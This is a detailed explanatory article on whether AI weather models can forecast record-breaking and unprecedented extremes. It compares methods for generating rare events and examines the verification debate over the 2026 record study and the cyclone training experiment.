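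The claim is still plausible. The noWP models, trained without strong storms from the Western Pacific, showed that FourCastNet can apply what it learned from strong storms elsewhere to a new region. But those models trained on thousands of maps of such storms, so they provide no evidence that five would be enough.

### The proposed loop

Hassanzadeh's abstract also describes a plan to connect the two parts. An AI model would guide the rare-event sampling, and the physics-based model would produce a few gray swans. Developers would retrain the AI model on them and use it to guide the next round. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning, because the system selects which new training data to produce. Each round should make the AI model's scores more accurate, which should make still rarer events practical to simulate.

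The heatwave test supports the first half of the loop by showing that an imperfect AI model can guide the search. The model used in the first round will be imperfect because it will not have trained on any gray swans. The second half depends on the unpublished retraining result, and nobody has reported running the whole loop. Each round would also pass the physics-based model's errors to the AI model. For example, if the climate model makes its strongest cyclones too weak, the AI model would learn to make them too weak as well.

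In *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning*, Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues (2026) plan to address part of this problem by combining climate-model results with historical observations to estimate probabilities. They argue that using machine learning to help generate the data is the only workable solution for rare climate events.

Work by Wikner and colleagues complicates the case for retraining, because it found that AI models can extrapolate to unprecedented week-long heat over a large region. The researchers trained two emulators on 100 years of PlaSim weather, had each simulate 92,000 years, and compared the results with 92,000 years of PlaSim itself. The emulators produced heatwaves far more extreme than any in their training data, with weather patterns similar to PlaSim's. They misjudged how often the heatwaves occur, partly because they smooth out fine detail and don't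 include soil moisture. A simple correction to the emulators' average and spread made their estimates more accurate than those from extreme-value statistics.

This result is compatible with the cyclone experiment. Averaging over a week and nine large grid cells removes the sharp local peaks that AI models predict least accurately, and a heatwave, unlike a cyclone, does not depend on a small, violent core. The result suggests that how much retraining a model needs will depend on the type of extreme.

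### Other ways to produce unseen extremes

Ensemble boosting also uses a physics-based model but starts from an extreme that the model has produced. Researchers go back to a point before the event, make tiny changes and rerun the model many times. Some of the new runs produce a more extreme event than the original. Erich Fischer, a co-author of the record study, has worked on this method since at least 2021. At first it produced only examples of what could happen. Fischer and others have since extended it to estimate return periods, by doing once the kind of copying that AI+RES does repeatedly.

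The main difficulty is timing the changes. If they come too late, the new runs have no time to diverge from the original, and if they come too early, most of the runs no longer lead to the event. Finkel and O'Gorman (2026), in *Rare event sampling for moving targets*, found that well-timed changes speed up probability estimates for extreme rain and heat in a climate model of a planet covered entirely by ocean. Boosting needs no AI. The evidence for it, as for AI+RES, comes from climate models and concerns estimating risk rather than forecasting next week's weather.

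The "gray swan factory" of Hakim and Agrawal searches for a disaster directly. They choose an outcome, such as very low pressure near the place where Hurricane Sandy struck the United States, and calculate which small changes to the starting weather would bring it about. This requires a weather model that can be differentiated, meaning that a computer can work out how every starting value affects the result. They use NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations of motion and adds learned corrections. The computer repeatedly adjusts the starting state to reduce

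J = (outcome − target)² + α · (average squared change to the starting state) + a penalty for noise

where α determines how strongly the calculation discourages large changes. After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, Hurricane Fiona, which reached 976 hPa near Nova Scotia in the unaltered forecast, instead reached 919 hPa off the mid-Atlantic coast two days after the start.

The storm's intensity depends largely on α, which the user chooses. With α five times higher, the pressure falls only to about 940 hPa, roughly the same as Sandy's, and without any restriction it falls to 896 hPa. Most of the effect comes from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of low pressure further west, rather than to the hurricane itself.

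Hakim and Agrawal say the method does not show how likely such a storm is. They made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the same starting state, and none produced anything close to the altered Fiona. The trough in their solution was also about as cold as the coldest air weather balloons have measured at that level over Virginia at that time of year. The storm may therefore be possible but extremely unlikely. Its strength is also uncertain, because the 2.8-degree version of the model they used for the search cannot represent a hurricane's core. When they ran the altered starting state in a finer version, the storm reached 929 hPa.

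Generative models produce whole weather sequences at once. Duke University researchers developed one such model for rainfall, StormGen, and tested it on severe storms missing from its training data. They withheld 96 storm periods from ten years of data for south-east Texas and generated 32 versions of each. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, they report that about a third of the versions of a typical storm came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak rainfall. This share did not fall steadily as the storms became more severe.

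Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017, was among the storms missing from the training data. From a single hour of its rainfall, StormGen generated 64 possible continuations. Their median rainfall over two catchments north of central Houston was 268 millimetres in 24 hours, compared with 168 in the reference data. The model went beyond its training data but overshot by 60 per cent, and its developers acknowledge that it tends to make storms too long and too wet. They recommend using the results to test flood defences, and correcting the frequencies before estimating return periods.

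The developers also report that generated storms fill gaps in short historical flood records. The evidence for this is weaker, because the detailed experiment added altered versions of real rainfall in place of StormGen's output.

A related model can work backwards from a disaster. *Extremes on Rewind* (2026) describes 1,000 different 66-hour weather sequences that all end in the same event, such as the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Emergency planners could use them to see how else a known disaster might develop. However, some of the sequences may be unrealistic, and they all end in an event that someone chose in advance.

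Rare-event sampling can also run entirely inside an AI model. In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) divide a hurricane's growth from 1,000 to 975 hPa into four steps and estimate the chance of each. If every step had a 30 per cent chance, a disturbance that reached 1,000 hPa would have a 0.8 per cent chance of completing all four. Estimating four moderate probabilities takes far fewer runs than waiting for the full sequence to occur. Across 98 starting states from the 2022 Atlantic season, the method was typically about 14 times as efficient as simple counting, with a range of 3 to 140 times.

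The resulting rates agreed well with simple counts from the same AI model, which confirms that the sampling works but not that the model's storms are realistic. With grid cells of one degree, the model cannot reproduce hurricanes of Category 3 or above. Because the AI model generates every storm, any failure to extrapolate would affect the rates directly. AI+RES avoids this risk by using a physics-based model for the simulation.

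### Extreme-value statistics

The cheapest way to estimate the risk of an unseen event is to fit a curve to the most extreme known values and extend it. For values above a high threshold, statisticians commonly use the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that such a value exceeds the threshold by more than z is

(1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. A small uncertainty in ξ has a large effect far from the data. Suppose one summer in ten exceeds the threshold and σ is 1.5 °C. The once-in-10,000-years temperature is then 5.6 °C above the threshold if ξ is −0.2, but 7.5 °C above it if ξ is −0.1. In the AI+RES comparison, each curve was fitted to only the hottest 40 of 400 summers, and with 40 values the standard error of ξ is about 0.13. The data could not distinguish between these two cases.

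More data would narrow the range, and AI models can supply them with little computing. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2026) fits extreme-value curves to very large sets of weather simulated by AI emulators. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026) shows the resulting maps of rainfall expected once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 years. Engineers need such estimates for critical infrastructure. But more simulated years reduce only the statistical uncertainty, and in the PlaSim test, 50,000 runs of an AI emulator gave a precise but wrong answer.

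Curve-fitting also produces no weather maps, so it cannot supply training examples for an AI forecasting model or show what kind of weather would cause the event.

### Building physics into the forecasting model

The methods above create extremes or estimate their frequency. Another approach is to change the AI weather model so that it needs fewer examples. In SIAM News, Sun and colleagues ask whether stronger physical constraints would improve extrapolation, which their gradient-wind test did not settle.

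In the record study, Zhang and colleagues also note that the AI models they tested do not enforce conservation of energy or any other physical constraint. They call for more testing and development before anyone relies on AI models alone for early warnings. Until then, the practical remedy is to keep running physics-based forecasts alongside them.

Hybrid models such as NeuralGCM solve the equations of motion directly, which should help with processes those equations describe, such as winds carrying hot air into a region. A learned component, trained on ERA5, represents processes the grid cannot resolve. In a tropical cyclone, these include much of the rising air and condensation that power the storm, so a hybrid model could still fail on cyclones stronger than any in its training data. Neither group's study included a hybrid model, but training NeuralGCM without strong cyclones, as Sun and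 colleagues did with FourCastNet, would test this.

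## The two April 2026 publications compared

Both groups warned that AI weather models are unreliable in unprecedented weather, but they asked different questions. The Geneva–Karlsruhe group compared finished AI models with a physics-based one on real record-breaking events. The Chicago–New York group compared versions of a single AI model that differed only in their training data.

| | Geneva–Karlsruhe record study | Chicago–New York cyclone experiment |
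|---|---|---|
| Publication | Science Advances, 29 April 2026 | PNAS, May 2025; summary in SIAM News, publicized on 16 April 2026 |
| Question | Do AI models forecast records as well as a physics-based model? | Can an AI model trained only on weak cyclones forecast strong ones? |
| Hazard | Heat, cold and wind over land | Tropical cyclones, measured by central pressure |
| Models | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (each in two variants), FuXi and HRES | 25 versions of FourCastNet |
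| Meaning of "unprecedented" | Beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that grid cell and calendar month | Stronger than any tropical cyclone left in the training set |
| Test events | About 249,000 local records in 2020, plus those of 2018 | 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 |
| Comparison | AI against physics | Training with strong storms against training without them |
| Main result | HRES had smaller errors on records at almost all lead times | Without strong storms in training, forecasts stalled at about 980 hPa; storms from other oceans helped |
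| Advice | Run both kinds of model in parallel | Test models on withheld extremes, and use physics-based models to create the missing examples |

### What each design can show

Removing strong storms from the training data isolates the effect of their absence, because the Rand models rule out the smaller amount of data as an explanation. But the experiment included no physics-based forecasts of the 20 storms, so it does not show whether AI or physics-based models forecast them better. An equivalent test for a physics-based model would be difficult to set up because such a model has no training set. Modellers would have to retune its approximate formulas without any strong storms and then use it to forecast Hurricane Lee.

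The record study ranks the models as a forecaster would use them. HRES's errors also give some indication of how hard the record days were to forecast. In the coarser-grid figures of Van Velthoven and colleagues, HRES's two-day error was slightly smaller on heat records than over all cases, while the three AI models' errors were 37 to 45 per cent larger. Record heat was therefore not simply harder for every model to forecast.

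But besides using equations, HRES has a finer grid than the three AI models, starts from different data and keeps track of soil moisture, which none of them takes as an input. The study cannot separate the effects of these differences from that of missing training data. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless call the one-sided errors strong evidence of a "structural extrapolation problem". Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that the results do not by themselves support such a strong conclusion.

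The cyclone experiment doesn't establish that a lack of strong events in the training data caused the heat errors either. It shows that such a lack can severely impair an AI model, but it involved a different model, a different hazard and a very large jump in intensity.

Zhang and colleagues also cite the cyclone result as early evidence that adding simulated extremes to the training data would help, because FourCastNet forecasts cyclones much better when its training data include strong ones. But the strong storms in the Full and Rand sets were real storms from ERA5, so the result doesn't show whether simulated ones would work as well.

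A single experiment could address both questions. Researchers would train one version of an AI model on all the data, a second without the strongest heatwaves, and a third with the same amount of data removed at random. They would then run all three versions and HRES on the same later heatwaves and check the forecasts against weather station measurements. Comparing the AI versions would show the effect of the missing data, and comparing them with HRES would show whether the physics-based model forecasts better.

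### Local records and learning from other regions

The two bodies of work also seem to conflict. In the cyclone experiment and the Dubai storm, AI models could forecast an event that was new to one region if similar events had occurred elsewhere. Most local heat records should be easy for such a model to forecast, since a temperature that breaks a record in Siberia is ordinary in Spain. Yet Zhang and colleagues found a consistent shortfall.

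*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* warned a year before the record study appeared that a local record can become an ordinary value when an AI model rescales its inputs by global statistics. Suppose June temperatures in a Siberian cell average 13 °C with a standard deviation of 6 °C, and the cell reaches 34 °C. That is (34 − 13)/6 = 3.5 standard deviations above the local average. If the global average is 5 °C with a standard deviation of 21 °C, the model receives (34 − 5)/21 ≈ 1.4, a value that is common in its training data.

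The output need not be unusual either. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that many deterministic AI models predict the change from the present state and add it to that state. If the Siberian cell was at 22 °C in the early morning, the model has to predict a rise of 12 degrees, which is normal for a clear summer day.

GraphCast's rainfall forecast for the Dubai storm exceeded the local training maximum by more than half. Sun and colleagues then retrained the model with rainfall in similar storms elsewhere capped at 30 millimetres. The retrained model still predicted the large-scale circulation correctly, but its Dubai rainfall forecast fell to slightly above 30 millimetres. GraphCast's limit for Dubai therefore seems to have depended on similar storms around the hemisphere. In the record study, by contrast, the AI models'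 errors grew with the distance from the local record.

One possible explanation is that different weather can produce similar temperatures. A hot June day in Siberia may follow weeks of stationary high pressure, with nearly continuous daylight and drying soil. The same temperature in Spain may require nothing unusual, and training on it may do little to help the model forecast the Siberian heat. Similarly, the deep midlatitude low-pressure systems in the noTC models' training data did not help them forecast strong tropical cyclones. A local or global limit on a single variable is therefore not enough to determine whether an event is new to a model.

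Researchers could test this explanation by searching the training data for a counterpart to each record, meaning the same kind of weather system producing equal or greater heat anywhere in the world. Sun and colleagues did this kind of search for the Dubai storm. If missing examples cause the shortfall, the AI models should do worse on records without a counterpart than on records that have one and beat the old mark by the same margin. If the errors are similar in both groups, missing examples are probably not the main cause. Zhang and colleagues did not divide their records this way.

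Translocation may also work only partially. The noWP models forecast strong Pacific storms, but not as well as the Full models did. The AI models in the record study also forecast some records, but too few and too weak. If so, the results hardly conflict, because learning from other regions could push a forecast beyond the local maximum but still leave it short of the real value. In the Dubai paper, Sun and colleagues write that neither that study nor the cyclone experiment rules out a limited ability to extrapolate. The cyclone result rules out only a large jump, from Category 2 to Category 5.

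A third possibility is that the shortfall has little to do with new weather, since a forecast of the average falls short even on familiar extremes. Running the AI models on the days between 1979 and 2017 that set the record thresholds would test this, because those days are in the training data. If the forecasts fell short by a similar amount, novelty could not be the reason.

Probabilistic models train on much the same past weather as deterministic models but do not forecast an average. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) found that they beat the IFS ensemble on record heat in every region. If missing examples were the main problem, changing the training objective should not have removed it.

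The AI forecasts may also contain the right information but need correcting. If a model always forecasts 38 °C before a 41 °C day, a forecaster who knows this can still issue the right warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES. After correction, GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed when the threshold rose to record levels. This measures what the forecasts could achieve after correction rather than what users receive today.

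*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) similarly attributes most differences in ranking to miscalibration, meaning forecasts that are systematically too high or too low, or that predict an event too often or too rarely. HRES forecasts records much more often than the AI models do. It therefore tends to rank higher when researchers look only at days on which an extreme occurred, while the AI models tend to rank higher when false alarms count more than misses.

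These findings are hard to reconcile with the precision–recall curves of Zhang and colleagues, in which HRES stayed ahead after they applied a common shift to all forecasts. Part of the difference may arise because they evaluated HRES and the AI models against different reference data. The
 correction may also contribute, because a single shift is much cruder than a full recalibration.

The record study is therefore weak evidence against translocation. Several causes could produce the shortfall it shows, and the later work suggests that how the models were trained to forecast matters more than whether their training data included such weather. The two groups may also disagree less than their wording suggests. Zhang and colleagues describe AI models as essentially interpolating between past weather patterns. Sun and colleagues speculate that translocation is itself a form of interpolation,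 if the network's internal representation places similar storms from different regions close together.

### How the announcements were received

Outside scientists were not surprised by the record study. Martin Schultz of the University of Cologne told Carbon Brief that the results justify continuing to use conventional models "in spite of their tremendous computational costs". Leonardo Olivetti said that many earlier studies had found problems with AI forecasts of extremes, and considered this study's exclusive focus on extremes to be its new contribution.

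In a November 2026 review, Messori and colleagues discuss both studies as tests of weather outside the training data and conclude that physics-based models still forecast record-breaking weather better. However, only a handful of the 73 papers they selected deal with records, and they excluded preprints, where most of the contrary evidence had appeared.

Some of the publicity went beyond the research. The University of Geneva opened its announcement with torrential rain and supercell thunderstorms, neither of which the study tested. A later article on the German technology site Heise, *Conventional weather models predict extreme events better than AI models*, lists precipitation among the records that HRES predicted better than the AI models. It also introduces AI forecasting with WeatherNext 2, a probabilistic model from Google DeepMind that the study did not include, so readers could easily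 assume the finding applied to it.

In the study, HRES was more accurate on records than the AI models, but it still missed many heat records and predicted many that did not occur. These results support a weaker claim than the one Engelke makes in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's announcement, that the laws of physics ensure that forecasts "are still reliable" in atmospheric states nobody has observed.

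Carbon Brief's article is mostly accurate, but it calls the forecasting systems "climate models" and misreads one result. The AI models' errors on records grow with lead time, like those of any forecast. The gap between AI and HRES is widest at short lead times and narrows because HRES's errors grow too. The article wrongly concludes from the wide early gap that AI models have more difficulty with the near future.

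The cyclone work had a similar history. In 2025 the University of Chicago announced that neural networks "cannot forecast weather events beyond the scope of existing training data", a general claim based on one model and one hazard. The version of its article on the University of California, Santa Cruz, website adds that AI models often fail on "unprecedented events like Category 5 hurricanes". Category 5 hurricanes are not unprecedented, and the FourCastNet versions that had trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well.

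The April 2026 press release, carried by Smart Cities Dive, wrongly gives Hurricane Harvey, which struck Texas in 2017, as an example of a Category 5 cyclone. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Harvey Tropical Cyclone Update* (2017) put Harvey's winds at 130 miles per hour (215 km/h) as it approached the coast, which made it Category 4, since Category 5 begins at 157 miles per hour.

Harvey is also an odd example, since rain caused most of its damage. The release describes the flooding as a once-in-2,000-years event. Harvey could count as a gray swan by that measure, but the cyclone experiment tested central pressure, not rainfall.

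WAMC's *AI and weather forecasts* (2026), a radio piece from 1 April, uses "gray swan" more loosely, applying it to the blizzard that hit the north-eastern United States that February, and then cites the Chicago research. The conventional US model predicted heavy snow several days ahead, while AI models gave less certain forecasts. The storm may be a fair example of a poor AI forecast, but it was only the ninth biggest on record in Manhattan, so it does not show how AI models perform in unprecedented weather.

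### Advice to weather services

Zhang and colleagues recommend that weather services fund and run physics-based and AI models in parallel. Because the two kinds of model make partly different mistakes, this advice holds regardless of why the AI models fell short.

Which forecast is more useful depends on what a warning costs. Messori and colleagues describe an analysis by Olivetti and others, in which HRES was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, and the European Centre's AIFS where protection is expensive. Suppose 100 damaging heat records occur. A physics-based model issues 150 warnings and catches 68 of them, while an AI model issues 50 warnings and catches 35. If each warning leads to protection that costs C and prevents a loss of L, the total costs are

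physics-based: 150C + 32L

AI: 50C + 65L

Following the physics-based model costs less when 100C is less than 33L, meaning that protection costs less than about a third of the loss. Opening a cooling centre probably meets that condition, but shutting down a factory may not.

Parallel AI and physics-based forecasts could also alert forecasters to a possible AI failure. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* calls for signals that would reveal when an AI model is failing, since all 255 noTC forecasts for Hurricane Lee agreed on the wrong outcome. A physics-based forecast of a much stronger storm would at least have given forecasters a reason to look again, although they still would not have known which forecast to believe.

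Messori and colleagues report some of the largest and most consistent gains for hybrid systems, which combine AI and physics-based models. In one case, researchers forecasting the North China floods of July 2023 ran a detailed regional physics-based model inside a global forecast from the AI model Pangu-Weather. This produced useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with three days when the global forecast came from the conventional US model. The AI model supplied the large-scale weather, which it predicts well, and the physics-based model supplied the intense local rain.

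Weather services could not simply switch off physics-based models. According to Beucler and colleagues, the best AI models depend on physics-based models for the reanalyses used in training and evaluation, and generally for the starting state of each forecast. Some AI forecasts for several weeks ahead also take physics-based forecasts as input, and even systems that learn directly from observations use products with physical modelling built in. A service that gave up its ten-day physics-based forecasts would still need the short ones for data assimilation. Data assimilation also produces the reanalyses in which new records have to appear before future AI models can train on them.

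The large centres already run AI models alongside physics-based ones. The European Centre put AIFS into operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version that July. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December 2025 with an AI ensemble and AIGFS, a model developed from GraphCast. It also combines the AI ensemble with its physics-based one to form a larger hybrid ensemble. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center have received live predictions from Google's WeatherNext Cyclones since June 2025, and *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* reports that the forecasters quickly adopted these predictions.

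## Why an average forecast looks too weak on record days

In the record study, the AI models' forecasts fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that the models cannot extrapolate. Several groups of researchers have since objected that a model can show the same pattern without this weakness. They point out that deterministic AI models, unlike HRES, forecast an average, and that any average looks too low on days that turned out extreme. These points are correct, but they explain the AI models' shortfall much better than they explain HRES's advantage.

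### An average and a single outcome

Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30, 32 or 40 °C. A forecast of 34 °C, the average of the three, has an average squared error of about 19. A forecast of 32 °C has about 23, and a forecast of 40 °C about 55. The best forecast by this measure is therefore a temperature that will not occur. In general,

average of (forecast − outcome)² = variance of the outcome + (forecast − mean outcome)²

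The variance doesn't depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when the forecast equals the mean. This is the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes possible given today's weather. A model trained on squared error learns to predict it, as Zhang and colleagues accept.

HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather from one starting state. In the example it might forecast 40 °C, which a well-trained AI model never would. Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES and a deterministic AI model therefore produce different kinds of forecast, and that comparing them mistakes a difference in kind for a difference in quality. Their study compared probabilistic AI models with the IFS ensemble on record heat.

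### Looking only at extreme days

If a day is equally likely to reach 30, 32 or 40 °C, the average forecast is 34 °C. Over many such days, its errors cancel because it is too high by 4 degrees, too high by 2 and too low by 6 equally often. But on the days that reach 40 °C, it is always 6 degrees too low, even though 34 °C is the correct average.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove this in general. If μ is a perfect conditional-mean forecast, Z the outcome and u the threshold for an extreme, then

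μ − (average of Z when Z > u) < 0

The forecast μ averages over high and low outcomes, but the selection keeps only the high ones. Raising the threshold u removes the lowest of the remaining outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same. This happens even if the model has no upper limit on what it can forecast. The proof applies to a fixed forecast situation, so real curves, which combine many places and dates, may not follow it exactly.

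Scoring forecasts only on extreme days also rewards exaggeration, since someone who forecasts 40 °C every day gets a perfect score on the days that reach 40 °C. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by the statistician Sebastian Lerch and others, named the problem after the choice it creates between an honest forecast and a good score.

### The size of the effect

A simple model with bell-shaped distributions gives an idea of the numbers. Let X be the temperature anomaly, meaning the departure from normal for the place and time of year, and write

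X = M + E

where M is a perfect mean forecast and E is the part of the weather it could not foresee. M and E are independent. If X has a standard deviation of 5 K and E one of 1.5 K, the share of the variance that M explains is

r = 1 − 1.5²/5² = 0.91

When the observed anomaly is x, the forecast was rx on average. A very hot day is usually one that was forecast to be hot and turned out even hotter. For an anomaly of 15 K, the average forecast is 13.65 K, which is 1.35 K too low. For 10 K, it is 0.9 K too low. The shortfall, (1 − r)x, grows linearly with the anomaly, as the AI models' errors did in the record study, so that linear growth is not evidence of a cap.

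Two days ahead, the AI models' errors over all cases were about 1 K on the coarser grid used by Van Velthoven and colleagues. If E is 1 K, the shortfall for a 15 K anomaly is only 0.6 K, whereas the bias for the largest heat records in Zhang and colleagues' plots approached 5 K. But some days are harder to forecast than others, and large surprises come mostly on the hard days. An error spread of 3 K on those days would produce a shortfall of 5.4 K for the same anomaly. It is impossible to say how much of the bias selection explains without knowing how uncertain the forecasts were on the record days.

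### A single simulation falls short too

The same model can represent HRES. Let its forecast be

D = M + E′

where E′ has the same spread as E but is independent of it. Such a simulation produces realistic extremes, but has no information about which of the possible outcomes will happen. On days with an anomaly of 15 K, the unforeseen part E averages 1.35 K, while E′ averages zero. The average of D on those days is therefore also 13.65 K. A single simulation falls short by exactly as much as the perfect mean, and its squared error is larger because E′ adds random scatter.

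| Forecast | RMSE on all days (K) | Average shortfall at 15 K (K) | RMSE at 15 K (K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect mean, M | 1.50 | 1.35 | 1.97 |
| Independent simulation | 2.12 | 1.35 | 2.47 |
| Simulation with E′ correlated 0.5 with E | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.63 |

This does not depend on the bell curve, because the random part of an independent simulation averages zero on the selected days, however extreme the outcomes are. Selection alone can produce the AI models' growing bias, but it would have produced the same bias in HRES, and HRES would have had the larger errors. In the record study, HRES had less bias and smaller errors than the AI models.

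Wessel and colleagues say HRES has small errors on records because a single simulation does not shrink towards the mean. That cannot be the full explanation, because an independent simulation strays from the mean in the wrong direction as often as in the right one. HRES can do better only if its departures from the mean resemble those of the outcome. When the two sets of departures have a correlation of 0.5, as in the last row of the table, the simulation is no better than the perfect mean over all days but clearly better on extreme ones. The record study found roughly this pattern for temperature at short lead times.

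### What HRES has in common with the outcome

Wessel and colleagues found direct evidence of such a resemblance. On record days in 2022, HRES was above the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80 per cent of cases, and often in the ensemble's top fifth. An independent simulation would be above a perfect mean only half the time.

HRES ran on a finer grid, so it may have contained information that the ensemble average lacked. The ensemble may also have been too cool, since observed temperatures were above all its members far more often than below all of them. Comparing HRES with the ensemble average on ordinary days would help to separate these explanations. If HRES was above the average about as often on those days as on record days, it was merely warmer in general.

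The resemblance may also come from the reference data. HRES-fc0, the dataset used to check HRES, comes from the same model on the same grid. If that model makes a mountain valley slightly too warm, both the forecast and the reference data will be too warm there, and the comparison won't show the error.

The way the study selected records probably helped HRES as well. In the main test, the study used ERA5 both to identify record days and to check the AI models, but it checked HRES against HRES-fc0. Days chosen because they were extreme in one dataset tend to be less extreme in another, and Zhang and colleagues noticed slightly milder heat and cold in HRES-fc0 on the ERA5 record days. HRES therefore had slightly less extreme temperatures to match than the AI models did.

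Many heat records in one dataset are not records in the other. In the 2020 data of Van Velthoven and colleagues, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records and HRES-fc0 has 4,102, but only 2,548 occur in both. Measured against HRES-fc0 in both cases, HRES's two-day error was 0.87 K on the ERA5 records and 1.16 K on the HRES-fc0 records. Selecting the records from ERA5 instead of HRES-fc0 therefore lowered HRES's measured error by about a quarter.

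HRES may also have had a real advantage from its finer grid or its information about soil moisture. The AI models do not produce perfect mean forecasts, so some of their shortfall may come from errors in the models themselves.

### How Zhang and colleagues defend their result

Zhang and colleagues discuss the forecaster's dilemma and agree that models should not be judged only by their error on observed records. They first note that errors over all days are similar in size for every model, and conclude that no model seems to catch extremes by inflating its forecasts. This is a weak defence. Errors over all days would expose a model that forecast a record every day, but records are so rare that a moderate excess of false ones hardly changes the overall error.

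Zhang and colleagues' precision–recall curves are a better answer because they include false alarms, but they too check HRES and the main AI models against different datasets. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for two-day heat forecasts with a common reference dataset. HRES did better on both measures against HRES-fc0, predicting 68 per cent of the records with 44 per cent precision, while GraphCast predicted 40 per cent with 40 per cent precision. When the reference was ERA5, GraphCast did better on both, predicting 34 per cent of the records with 74 per cent precision, compared with 25 per cent and 35 per cent for HRES.

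The best defence of the record study's result is the test limited to cases in which HRES and the operational GraphCast both forecast a record. HRES had smaller errors there too. In any set of cases chosen from the forecasts alone, a perfect mean forecast, M, should have a smaller expected error than an independent simulation, which adds only noise once M is known. The forecaster's dilemma therefore cannot explain HRES's smaller errors in this test.

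But the test leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast and every false alarm that HRES raised alone. Its result may also depend on using HRES-fc0 as truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar test with the standard GraphCast, which starts from ERA5, and found 1,716 cases in which both models forecast record heat two days ahead. In those cases, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5 (1.07 K, versus 1.31 K for HRES), but HRES had the smaller error when measured against HRES-fc0 (0.90 K, versus 1.09 K for GraphCast).

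### Changing the reference data reverses the ranking

Zhang and colleagues had checked each model against its own reference data, but Van Velthoven and colleagues checked all the models against ERA5 and then against HRES-fc0. The table shows the errors of two-day forecasts for 2020 in both comparisons, which use the same ERA5 records.

| | HRES against ERA5 | GraphCast against ERA5 | HRES against HRES-fc0 | GraphCast against HRES-fc0 |
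|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, all cases (K) | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
| Heat records (K) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records (K) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind, all cases (m/s) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wind records (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold records, GraphCast does better than HRES when both are scored against ERA5, but worse when both are scored against HRES-fc0. Pangu-Weather and FuXi show the same reversal. The forecasts and selected days are identical in both comparisons, so only the choice of reference dataset can have changed the ranking. The reversal also appears over all cases, so it is not specific to extremes. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that the disagreement does not show which dataset is closer to the real atmosphere.

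Neither half of the table is a fair comparison for temperature, because in each half only one of the two models started from the dataset used as truth. The operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather partly avoid this problem because they start from the same data as HRES. Zhang and colleagues tested them against HRES-fc0, and HRES still did better on records. That result is more persuasive than the main comparison, though it still uses HRES's own analysis as truth.

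The evidence on wind favours HRES more clearly. It has a smaller error on wind records than all three AI models against both datasets, whichever dataset is used to select the records. Strong winds cover small areas, so averaging over slightly different positions weakens them in a mean forecast, but the calculation above suggests that this alone would not give HRES the smaller error. Its finer grid may have helped, or the AI models may have smoothed the wind more than a perfect mean would. However, when HRES and an AI model both forecast a wind record, the AI model's forecast was closer to ERA5 in all three pairings.

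### Recalibrating every model in the same way

Before the record study, researchers worried more that comparisons were unfair to physics-based models. In 2024 Leonardo Olivetti and Gabriele Messori found that AI models were marginally better than HRES on the most extreme 5 per cent of heat and wind events. They warned that RMSE was not a fully independent test, because the AI models had been trained to minimise it. They looked only at cases in which an extreme had occurred, as did Zhang and colleagues, who later found the opposite ranking for records.

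Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, proposed correcting every model in the same way before comparing them. Their method replaces each single forecast with a set of weighted outcomes, drawn from what happened after similar forecasts at that place and lead time. A higher forecast must never lead to a lower set of outcomes. Within that rule, the method finds the sets with the best average continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

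CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ · average of |X − X′|

Here y is the actual outcome, and X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast set. Lower scores are better. If the temperature reaches 42 °C, a forecast that gives 38 and 42 °C equal chances scores 2 − 1 = 1, while a single forecast of 38 °C scores 4.

The corrected score depends only on how a model ranks the days, not on the temperatures it predicts. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and derived four forecasts from the same information, including the mean, the median and a high value that the outcome exceeds one time in ten. Their RMSEs ranged from 7.58 for the mean to 12.46 for the high value, but all four had a corrected score of 3.52. When they used the same forecasts to predict the square of the outcome, the high forecast had the lowest RMSE, only because its values were larger.

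GraphCast did better than HRES for pressure, temperature and wind at every lead time from one to ten days when the method was applied to all weather in 2020, with the models starting from the same analysis and checked against it. Pangu-Weather generally did better than HRES for pressure and wind but worse for temperature. With the ERA5 version of GraphCast, the temperature ranking again depended on which dataset was used as truth.

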